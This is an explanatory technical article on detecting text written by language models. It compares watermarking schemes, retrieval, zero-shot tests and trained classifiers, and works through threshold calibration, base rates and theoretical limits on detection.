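# Detecting text written by language models: watermarks, retrieval, zero-shot tests and trained classifiers

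## What the four methods look for and what each needs

Detecting machine-written text means deciding whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produced a passage. Universities ask this about essays, and journals about peer reviews. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, trace the research back to at least 2019, when a tool called GLTR was released to spot the output of early models such as GPT-2. But Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, dates the field largely from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.

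In their survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) conclude that people cannot reliably tell machine prose from human prose, although Geng and Poibeau cite newer work in which people learned to do it well.

Since August 2026 the EU has required providers to mark generated text in a form that software can recognise. Anthropic says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that it now watermarks the output of its supported models worldwide. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported in early October that OpenAI would mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks and let developers who use its API opt in. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published a day earlier, OpenAI called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

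A checker can look for four traces: a watermark, a stored copy of the text, unusual predictability, and habits of style. The way a model produces a sentence helps explain where they come from.

### How a model writes

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, explains this process.

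Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose a model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.3 and "damp" 0.1, and almost nothing to any other word. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.6, the next word is "grey". If it is between 0.6 and 0.9, the next word is "overcast", and if it is above 0.9, the next word is "damp". Over a thousand runs, "grey" should come up about 600 times.

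Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$ it squares the probabilities, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum of 0.46 gives roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the model writes "grey" every time.

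Entropy measures how much real choice the distribution leaves. In bits, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. For three options, it runs from 0, when one is certain, to about 1.58, when all three are equally likely.

| Temperature | "grey" | "overcast" | "damp" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 |

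Two other common settings remove the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so k = 2 would remove "damp" and leave "grey" and "overcast" at about 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. Entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain, and that training on human feedback can lower entropy further.

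The subject of a text also matters. In another of Anthropic's examples, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so entropy is close to zero. There is no alternative word for a watermark to favor, and a predictability test provides almost no evidence because a person would write the same word. Both methods therefore work poorly on passages full of fixed names, formulas and quotations.

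### Four traces

A watermark is a pattern in word choice that the provider adds while the model generates text. In Anthropic's scheme, each word is drawn using a number computed from a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of an arbitrary random number. A word such as "grey" that the model would choose about six times in ten still appears about that often across many different contexts, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words match them more often than they would by chance. Some older watermarks alter finished text by swapping synonyms or inserting special characters, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that these can leave visible artefacts. Google's and Anthropic's schemes can be applied only while the model is writing.

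Retrieval looks for a stored copy of the text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that a provider keep every output of its model in a database and let outsiders submit texts for comparison. The search can compare shared words or numerical summaries of meaning, and it flags a text as machine-written when the closest stored output is similar enough. Krishna and colleagues point out that because the evidence is in the database, it does not matter how human the writing looks. A well-known argument that detection is impossible therefore does not apply to their method, they say, because it assumes that machine prose will become indistinguishable from human prose.

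A zero-shot test needs no record from the provider. The tester runs the text through a language model, called the scoring model, and checks how probable each word was in its context. A model drawing from the toy distribution writes "damp" one time in ten, while a person who was out in the drizzle may write it without hesitation. Such differences add up over a few hundred words, and machine text tends to have low perplexity, meaning that the scoring model gives its words high probability on average. The test is called "zero-shot" because it doesn't have to be trained on labelled examples. Its weakness is that plenty of human writing is predictable too, and the test can mistake it for machine text.

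A trained classifier learns the patterns of machine prose from examples. Its builders collect human texts, prompt one or more models to write comparable ones, and train a model to tell the two apart, as *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes. Anthropic mentions overuse of the word "quietly" among the tells that commercial detectors such as Pangram can use, but many other patterns are combinations of features that nobody has listed. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, describe such classifiers as strong on text like their training data but weaker on text from new models or on new subjects.

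Surveys group these methods differently. Fraser and colleagues count three families: watermarks, statistical and stylistic analysis, and classifiers built on pre-trained language models. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar list and discusses human-assisted detection alongside it. *AI-Generated Text Detection* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists four: watermarking and retrieval, which it groups as "active", and surface features of language and language-model-based methods, which it groups as "passive". The main difference is that many three-family lists omit retrieval. Dathathri and colleagues include it but still count three families, because they treat zero-shot tests and trained classifiers as one.

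### What each method requires

The four methods differ most in what has to be in place before anyone can run a check.

| Method | Who must cooperate | What someone must keep | Whose text it can find | Text already in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The provider, before the text exists | The key, and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens | Models that write with that key | Only if the model was adding the mark at the time |
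| Retrieval | The provider, which logs outputs and runs the search | A database of outputs | Models whose outputs are in the database | Only if the log goes back far enough |
| Zero-shot test | Nobody | A scoring model | Any model in principle, with uneven results | Yes |
| Trained classifier | Nobody, given sample texts | Labelled human and machine texts, and the classifier | Mostly models similar to those in the training texts | Yes |

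Watermarking needs the provider's cooperation to detect the text as well as to generate it, because the provider decides who may run the check. Puccetti notes that checking for one widely used watermark requires only the key and the tokenizer, not the model's probabilities, so it takes little computation. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions, and to some enterprises that must check their own output. Private individuals don't have access yet.

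Even when a provider watermarks its models' output, some of the text may not be reliably marked. Anthropic warns that text from six older Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting. A negative result for Claude's key also doesn't rule out that another company's model wrote the text.

Retrieval requires more from the provider, which has to store the responses it sends to users. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that letting the public search all those responses creates a privacy risk, even if the search returns only yes or no. They also acknowledge that retrieval fails for open models, which people can download and run themselves, because no provider sees the output. Watermarks added during sampling have a similar problem, since anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Puccetti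 suggests a separate approach for open models, called structural marking, but the realistic options for ordinary text from an unknown open model are a zero-shot test or a classifier.

A zero-shot test would ideally score a text with the model that wrote it. Xiang and colleagues point out that closed services such as GPT-4 Turbo do not reveal the probabilities that many tests need, so the tester has to use a substitute. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that results suffer when the true model is unknown. Dathathri and colleagues expect the differences between human and machine prose to shrink as models improve, so trained classifiers will need new training texts and new calibration.

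### What counts as machine-written

All of this depends on "machine-written" having a definite meaning, which Geng and Poibeau argue it lacks. They compare three published definitions. One, from a 2023 survey, covers any natural-language text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". A second covers the output of any generation system that uses a neural language model. The third, from Wu and colleagues, requires the content to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent. If a model corrects the commas in a student's essay, the essay is machine-written under the first definition, but its status under the third is doubtful.

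Fraser and colleagues order the ways of producing text with a model by how much a person contributes. At one end, the model decides everything ("Please write a story"). Next, a person supplies a topic or message. Further along, the person supplies all the content and the model paraphrases, summarises, translates or polishes it. At the other end, the person and the model share the writing, through later edits or by writing alternate sections. Detection generally gets harder as the person contributes more. Geng and Poibeau object that detectors usually target text from the most common and direct prompts, so their published scores apply to little else.

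Geng and Poibeau illustrate the point with the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. They had five models polish or rewrite it under four slightly different instructions, then ran the results through Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot test that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-generated. Turing's original scored 33% with one scoring model and 17% with another. The twenty machine versions ranged from 19% to 79% with the first scoring model and from 11% to 89% with the second. Ten of them scored lower than the original on the first, and eight on the second. GPT-3.5's version scored 27% with the first scoring model when the instruction was "Polish the following passage" and 79% when "Please" was added in front. One short, famous paragraph with a single output per instruction is too little to estimate an error rate from, but these results make it hard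 to treat such a score as a measure of how much a model contributed.

The EU's AI Act also does not clearly define the boundary. Article 50(2) exempts systems that "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, but Puccetti observes that nobody has defined "assistive".

Anyone who runs a check therefore needs to know which version of the question it can settle. A watermark gives evidence of whether the model chose the words. A translation by Claude counts as Claude's because the model picks every word. An essay that Claude only proofread may show no watermark, because a few corrections are too little to detect. Anthropic also says the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

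Retrieval, by contrast, will match the proofread essay if the model returned the whole corrected text, because that text is in the database, even though the student wrote nearly every word. A match establishes that the model once produced something very close to this text, but not where the content came from.

A zero-shot score measures only how predictable the wording is, regardless of who drafted it. What a trained classifier counts as "machine-written" depends on how people labelled its training texts. If they labelled essays polished by a model as "human", the classifier learns to classify such essays as human too. Some researchers have tried to identify the model's role in a text, but Geng and Poibeau find no generally accepted way to do it.

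The hardest case may be an essay that a person writes from a model's outline. The model supplied the ideas and their order, but the person chose the words, so the essay has no watermark and there is no particular reason for its style to look artificial. A provider's database would hold the outline, but the essay might not resemble it closely enough to match.

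## How to set a threshold and read a positive result

All four methods require someone to choose a threshold in advance. Each method produces a score, such as the similarity to the nearest stored text or the average predictability of the wording, and the detector reports machine writing if the score is above the threshold. If a low score indicates machine writing, as with perplexity, the software reverses the sign first.

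A threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of human texts that score above it, and the detection rate, which is the share of machine texts that do. Papers also call the detection rate "true positive rate", "recall" or "power". Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector that flags every text has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

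A score of 0.5 from one tool isn't comparable to a score of 0.5 from another, even though many scores run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 on RAID, a large benchmark of human and machine texts. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of the human texts and GLTR flagged 99.3%, while Binoculars, another zero-shot test, flagged almost none. Raising GLTR's threshold to 0.95 reduced its false positive rate to 0.05%.

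### What AUROC hides

Researchers often evaluate a detector across all thresholds instead of choosing one. They plot the detection rate against the false positive rate and report the area under the curve, the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC covers false positive rates from 0 to 100%, but anyone who might accuse a writer can use only the lowest of these rates. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the range, so a detector that caught no machine text at those rates and all of it at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99. In a more ordinary case, where human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a detection rate of 50% at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.90 to only 30%.

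Measured results vary even more. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) tested detectors on English text from four open models and on human text that those models had rewritten. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested detectors on Kazakh text, with thresholds aimed at 1%.

| Source | Detector and text | AUROC | Detection rate at about 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrone and Romano | Fast-DetectGPT, machine text | 0.990 | 91.2% |
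| Perrone and Romano | Binoculars, machine text | 0.983 | 93.5% |
| Perrone and Romano | RADAR (a trained classifier), machine text | 0.913 | 66.8% |
| Perrone and Romano | Fast-DetectGPT, rewritten human text | 0.874 | 30.8% |
| Ozaman | Binoculars with a Gemma model | 0.931 | 50.3% |
| Ozaman | Fast-DetectGPT with a Kazakh-adapted model | 0.849 | 9.8% |
| Ozaman | Fast-DetectGPT with a Llama model | 0.814 | 16.5% |

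A detector with a lower AUROC can even catch more machine text than one with a higher AUROC. Binoculars has a slightly lower AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT on the English machine text but catches more of it. The Llama version of Fast-DetectGPT also catches more machine text than the Kazakh-adapted version despite a lower AUROC. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) also reports that detectors with similar AUROCs can perform differently at low false positive rates and differ in how stable their thresholds are.

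A classifier can have a near-perfect AUROC and still have a poorly chosen threshold. One that Ozaman trained had an AUROC of 0.998 but flagged 7.6% of the human passages at its default threshold of 0.5.

### How many flags are right

The false positive rate is the chance that a detector flags a text written by a person. Someone with a flagged essay needs to know the chance that a machine wrote it, which also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all those checked.

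Suppose a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 texts. If 1,000 of them are machine-written, it catches 800 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human texts, so about 90% of its flags are right. If only 100 are machine-written, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 99 human texts, so only about 45% of its flags are right.

| Machine-written texts in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
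|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |

With base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}.$$

Odds make the calculation easier. A flag multiplies the odds of machine writing by $d/f$, which here is 80. Odds of 1 to 9 become 80 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 80 to 99. The starting odds have to come from outside the detector. A teacher who checks one essay because it cites a book that doesn't exist starts with much higher odds than a university that scans every submission.

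Srinivasan (2024) judged in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for uses such as education. If 10% of the texts checked are machine-written and a detector catches 80% of them, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for 99% of its flags to be right. The risk of a false flag also grows with repeated checks. At a 1% rate, a student who writes 20 essays without help has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

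A flag from a poor detector may be almost worthless as evidence. Ozaman tested two widely downloaded detectors, both trained on English, on Kazakh text and calculated that if 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of one detector's flags and 97% of the other's would be false.

### Fixing the threshold on human texts

The false positive rate depends only on human texts, so setting a threshold requires no machine writing at all. The procedure is short:

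1. Collect texts that people certainly wrote, in the language, genre and length that the detector will face. Age is the simplest proof of authorship: Ozaman used only passages from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.
2. Set some of them aside for a final test, and keep all of them out of any classifier's training data.
3. Score the rest with the same software and settings as in real use, and sort the scores.
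4. Choose a target rate $\alpha$. With $m$ texts, place the threshold so that at most $\alpha m$ of them, rounded down, score above it. For 1,000 texts and a 1% target, that is the 990th score from the bottom.
5. Count the false positives among the texts set aside, and report that rate alongside the target.

The rule in step 4 comes from *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026). A slightly stricter version, called conformal calibration, uses the 991st score as the threshold. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) explains its guarantee, which applies if a new human text is exchangeable with the calibration texts, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. The new text's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance of a false positive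 is 10 in 1,001, just under 1%, compared with 11 in 1,001 under the rule in step 4.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, note that a conformal threshold for 1% exists only with at least 99 human texts. By the same formula, 0.1% takes 999. These are bare minimums. The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, and a checker has only one. In simulations with a 1% target, Janga and Zhan found how far the true rate can stray:

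| Human texts used | True false positive rate in 95% of draws |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02–3.71% |
| 500 | 0.28–2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52–1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64–1.37% |

This difference matters when few of the texts are machine-written. If the actual false positive rate is 1.78% instead of 1%, and the detection rate stays at 80%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 45% to 31% in the pile with 100 machine texts.

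*IdeaLens* (2026) uses a sensible working standard: it sets a threshold only where at least 25 false positives are expected. That requires 2,500 human texts for a 1% rate and 25,000 for 0.1%. A count of 25 has a standard deviation of about five, so 2,500 texts estimate a 1% rate to within roughly 0.6–1.4%, or two standard deviations either way. In the final test, if 300 human texts produce no false positives, the true rate is probably below 1%. The same assurance for 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts.

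A single teacher can't collect that many essays, and 30 are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) tried calibration sets of 30, 50 and 200 essays with a 5% target, and the average false positive rate moved closer to 5% as the sets grew.

Some published guarantees cover the share of machine texts that a detector misses. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets a threshold that limits this share, using the fact that its statistic approximately follows a bell curve when the text comes from a known model. That threshold does not by itself limit false accusations to a chosen rate.

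### When the texts differ from the calibration set

Length is the easiest mismatch to overlook. Many zero-shot scores are averages over tokens, and an average over a few tokens varies more than one over hundreds. Janga and Zhan calculate that if the average human score stays the same at every length, a threshold that gives 1% false positives on long texts gives 5.0% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter.

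Binoculars behaves much like this. A threshold set for 5% false positives on 200-token passages flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. Very short human passages look less predictable on average, probably because the scoring model has so little context, so a plain likelihood test flagged only 1% of them. It also missed nearly all the short machine texts.

The false positive rate also depends on genre. When Janga and Zhan set a single threshold for a 5% false positive rate on a mixture of 50-token passages, the likelihood test flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. The overall rate was close to 5%, but someone who writes encyclopedia articles would face a much higher one.

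The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each length and kind of text, and for groups such as second-language writers. Separate thresholds for each length brought the average false positive rate back to about 5% at every length. But each threshold needs its own calibration set, and even with the correct false positive rate, a short text may contain too little evidence to classify. Janga and Zhan therefore let the detector return "insufficient evidence" when its detection rate at a given length is too low. When they required a detection rate of 80%, every detector abstained at every length they tried, up to 200 tokens. The best result came from Binoculars, which detected 59% of model-written texts at 200 tokens with a 5% false positive rate. They estimate that the likelihood test would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%.

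Calibration on human texts also doesn't measure the detection rate, which depends on the model that wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which Binoculars had an AUROC of 55% on text from Claude and at least 88% on text from several other models. A new model can make flags less trustworthy without changing the false positive rate. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 10% in the example with 1,000 machine texts, the detector correctly flags 100 of them and still wrongly flags 90 human texts.

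### Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how good the best possible detector could be. Their answer depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |M(s) - H(s)|$$

Here $M(s)$ is the probability that the machine writes the text $s$, and $H(s)$ is the probability that a person does. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common.

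In a one-word version of the earlier weather report, the model still writes "grey", "overcast" and "damp" 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while people write them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the TV, which is half their sum, is 0.2. A detector that flags every "grey" report catches 60% of the model's reports and wrongly flags 40% of the human ones. That gap of 20 percentage points equals the TV, and no other rule gives a larger one.

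The same holds for texts of any length: the detection rate can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV. On the plot, the curve must stay under a line that starts at a height of TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The line cuts a triangle with two sides of length $1 - \mathrm{TV}$ off the unit square. The remaining area is $1 - (1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$, which gives the bound:

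$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The proof is sound, so the dispute is about how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models improve. Because computing TV for real text is impractical, they showed this with small networks trained on an artificial language, and with four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting the vocabulary into five groups. These results are weak evidence about current models. The inequality also lets us calculate a minimum TV from a detector's measured results. Perrone and Romano measured a 93.5% detection rate for Binoculars at 1% false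 positives, which implies an average TV of at least 0.925 between their human and machine texts.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that TV grows with the amount of text. In the weather example, it is 0.2 for one word, 0.32 for two independent words and above 0.97 for a hundred. They show that TV approaches 1 exponentially as independent samples accumulate. The number of samples needed for detection grows with $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, so halving the TV of a single sample roughly quadruples that number. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

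Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are not independent, and that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent text, though it then requires more text. Their reply is most convincing for a source such as a social media account with hundreds of posts. Single texts are also easier to detect when they are longer. The detection rate that Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars rose from 10.5% at 10 tokens to 59.1% at 200. These results are consistent with the bound, because its total variation distance refers to whole texts and can be larger for longer ones.

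The pessimistic conclusion doesn't apply to watermarks either, for a different reason. Watermarks change how the machine text is generated, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that TV can then be high and the limit close to 1. Even with a distortion-free watermark, human and machine text can be very far apart for someone who has the key and can recompute the numbers behind the draws, provided the passage is long enough and leaves the model enough choice. Without the key, the text is as hard to recognise as before, because the watermark leaves the model's next-token distribution unchanged on average over all keys.

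The bound matters again when someone paraphrases the output, because it then depends on how closely the paraphraser's wording resembles the wording people would use for the same content. If the two are nearly alike, a detector must either miss most of the paraphrases or flag many human-written texts.

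## Embedding a watermark while the text is generated

To add a watermark, the provider's software makes each choice of token depend on a secret key and the preceding text.

### Keys and hashing

The software puts the key and the last few tokens (the context window) through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input. Doing this for each candidate token $v$ gives a number between 0 and 1:

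$$r_v = \mathrm{PRF}(v, \text{window}, \text{key})$$

PRF stands for pseudorandom function. In the weather report, the window might be "was cold and", and the numbers might be 0.5 for "grey", 0.9 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "damp". If the window were "was wet and", the software would get three unrelated numbers. Only someone with the key can predict or recompute the numbers.

Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays out as usual, but someone who knows the digits can later tell from the list of moves that they came from pi.

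The schemes differ in how they turn these numbers into a choice of token.

### Green lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known early scheme in 2023. The key and the preceding token split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The software then adds a constant $\delta$ to the raw score of every green token before converting the scores to probabilities. This multiplies the green probabilities by $e^\delta$ and rescales everything to add up to 1:

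$$p'_v = \frac{p_v\, e^{\delta g_v}}{\sum_u p_u\, e^{\delta g_u}}$$

Here $g_v$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose $\delta = 2$, so the multiplier is about 7.4, and only "overcast" is green. Its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.76, while "grey" falls from 0.60 to 0.21 and "damp" from 0.10 to 0.03. At the next position the window is different, so the lists are different too. Over a few hundred tokens, the share of green tokens in the text is higher than $\gamma$, the share a person would use by chance.

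The boost does little when one token is almost certain to come next. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 0.999 and is red while every alternative is green, the model still writes it 99.3% of the time. A stricter version of the scheme bans red tokens, so the model would get the title of Newton's book wrong whenever "Mathematica" was red.

Green lists change the model's word probabilities even when averaged over all keys. If each of the three weather words is equally likely to be green or red and $\delta = 2$, the average probability of "grey" falls from 0.60 to 0.54, and that of "damp" rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The effect is similar to raising the temperature slightly. But the scheme can mark text at temperature zero, where the other three schemes cannot because no word is drawn at random.

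### Choosing the largest keyed number

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that does not change each token's probability when averaged over all possible keys. For every token $v$, the software computes $r_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the probability the model assigns to the token and $r_v$ is a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 derived from a secret key and the preceding tokens. It then writes the token with the largest result.

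| Word | Probability $p$ | Keyed number $r$ | $r^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| "overcast" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.704 |
| "damp" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.028 |

"Overcast" is chosen here, although "grey" is twice as probable. "Damp" has a higher keyed number than "grey" but scores far lower, because its exponent of 10 shrinks any number that isn't very close to 1.

The rule is the only natural one that chooses each token with exactly its probability $p_v$. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) explain it as a race in *TextSeal2*, a paper on Meta's watermark. Each token runs a lane of length $-\ln r_v$ at speed $p_v$, and the software writes the token that finishes first. In the example, the finishing times are 1.16 for "grey", 0.35 for "overcast" and 3.57 for "damp".

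If $r_v$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the finishing time of token $v$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $p_v$. The chance that it is still running at time $t$ is $e^{-p_v t}$. For $v$ to win at time $t$, it must finish then and all the others must still be running. The density of that event is

$$p_v e^{-p_v t} \prod_{u \neq v} e^{-p_u t} = p_v e^{-t},$$

since the probabilities add up to 1. Adding this up over all times gives $p_v$. "Grey" therefore wins for 60% of keys, "overcast" for 30% and "damp" for 10%, just as in ordinary sampling. The winners tend to have high keyed numbers, and a detector looks for that excess.

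### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text, which is also the basis of Claude's watermark, draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and compares them in a knockout tournament. The candidates may include the same token more than once. In each round, the key and the context window determine a new score for every token in the vocabulary, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Candidates are paired, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random.

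Suppose the software draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "damp", and the key gives these scores:

| Word | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 0 | 0 |
| "overcast" | 1 | 1 |
| "damp" | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, "overcast" beats "grey" and "damp" beats the other "grey". In the second, "overcast" beats "damp", and the software writes it.

A different draw of candidates could have produced a different winner, since four copies of "grey" would have made "grey" the winner whatever the scores. For a single round, a short formula gives each token's chance of winning:

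$$p'_v = p_v\,(1 + g_v - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_u p_u g_u$$

Here $g_v$ is the token's score in that round and $\bar g$ is the average score, weighted by probability. In the first round $\bar g$ is 0.4, and the probabilities of "grey", "overcast" and "damp" change from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Applying the formula again with the second set of scores gives 0.19, 0.73 and 0.08. The formula also makes long tournaments practical. Without it, a tournament of 30 rounds, the most that Sander and colleagues tried, would need more than a billion candidates. With it, the software can apply the formula 30 times and draw one token.

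Averaged over all keys, $g_v$ and $\bar g$ are both one half, so they cancel and each token keeps its original probability. The cancellation depends on comparing candidates in pairs. If three candidates were compared at once and two were "grey", a fair draw would choose "grey" two times in three. In the tournament, "grey" would win outright a quarter of the time, lose outright a quarter of the time, and win two thirds of the ties that make up the other half. It would therefore win only seven times in twelve, so frequent words would be chosen less often than their original probabilities require.

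### textGrain's blocks and budget

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, takes a more elaborate route so that the developer can set how much of the choice depends on the key. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the procedure:

1. The key and the context window divide the vocabulary into $B$ blocks. They also fill a table of $B$ rows and $m$ columns with random-looking numbers $G_{bj}$.
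2. The software adds up the model's probabilities within each block, to get $P_b$.
3. It builds a second table, $\pi$, of the same size. Each row of $\pi$ must add up to the block's probability $P_b$, and each column to $1/m$. Within those limits, the software puts as much probability as it can where the keyed numbers are high.
4. The key selects one column, $j$. The software draws a block with probabilities $m\pi_{bj}$, using fresh randomness.
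5. It draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

Step 3 is an optimal-transport problem, the kind of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to move goods from warehouses to shops. Here the software ships probability from blocks to columns, and a table that meets the row and column totals is a coupling. The approach builds on work such as Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, which aimed at text with little entropy, such as code. textGrain adds a limit on how closely the block may depend on the column:

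$$\max_\pi \sum_{b,j} \pi_{bj}\, G_{bj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{b,j} \pi_{bj} \ln \frac{\pi_{bj}}{P_b / m} \le \beta H$$

The sum on the right measures how much the column reveals about the block, and it is zero when the two are independent. $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, in the same units as the sum. $\beta$, the entropy budget, is the share of $H$ that the key may use up.

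A version with two blocks and two columns shows the effect. One block contains "grey" and has probability 0.6, and the other contains "overcast" and "damp" and has a total probability of 0.4. In this example, the keyed numbers are higher for the "grey" block in column 1 and for the other block in column 2.

| Entropy budget $\beta$ | Chance of "grey" in column 1 | Chance of "grey" in column 2 |
|---|---|---|
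| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.47 or more | 100% | 20% |

At zero, the key has no influence, so there is no watermark. At 0.10, the column shifts the odds but doesn't determine the choice. The two columns average 60% in every row of the table, so the model's probabilities are preserved. If the software selects the second block, it still chooses "overcast" three times as often as "damp".

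### Distortion-free over a token, a text or many texts

Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text with pairs, and textGrain are all distortion-free for a single token, meaning they leave its probabilities unchanged on average over keys. But a provider doesn't choose a new key for each token, and the guarantee can fail for longer stretches of text.

Suppose the same context window occurs twice in one weather report, and the model gives the three words the same probabilities both times. In ordinary sampling, the words chosen after each occurrence match 46% of the time. In Aaronson's scheme they always match, because the software reuses the same random numbers. The scheme therefore preserves the probability of each word on its own but not the probability of the pair. The match also makes the next window more likely to repeat, so the model can get stuck writing the same phrase over and over.

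Dathathri and colleagues address this by keeping a list of the windows already used in a text. When one recurs, the software draws the next token in the ordinary way, without the key. This makes the scheme distortion-free over a whole text but leaves some tokens unmarked. The share of unmarked tokens depends on the kind of text. Sander and colleagues found that, in long reasoning traces, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window on general questions and 34% on programming problems.

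They also tried an alternative that keeps those positions marked. When a race ends, each losing token still has some distance left to run. A property of the exponential distribution makes these remaining distances as random as a new set of numbers, so the software can use them for the next race. On programming problems, this raised the detection rate for 512-token answers by 7.6 percentage points.

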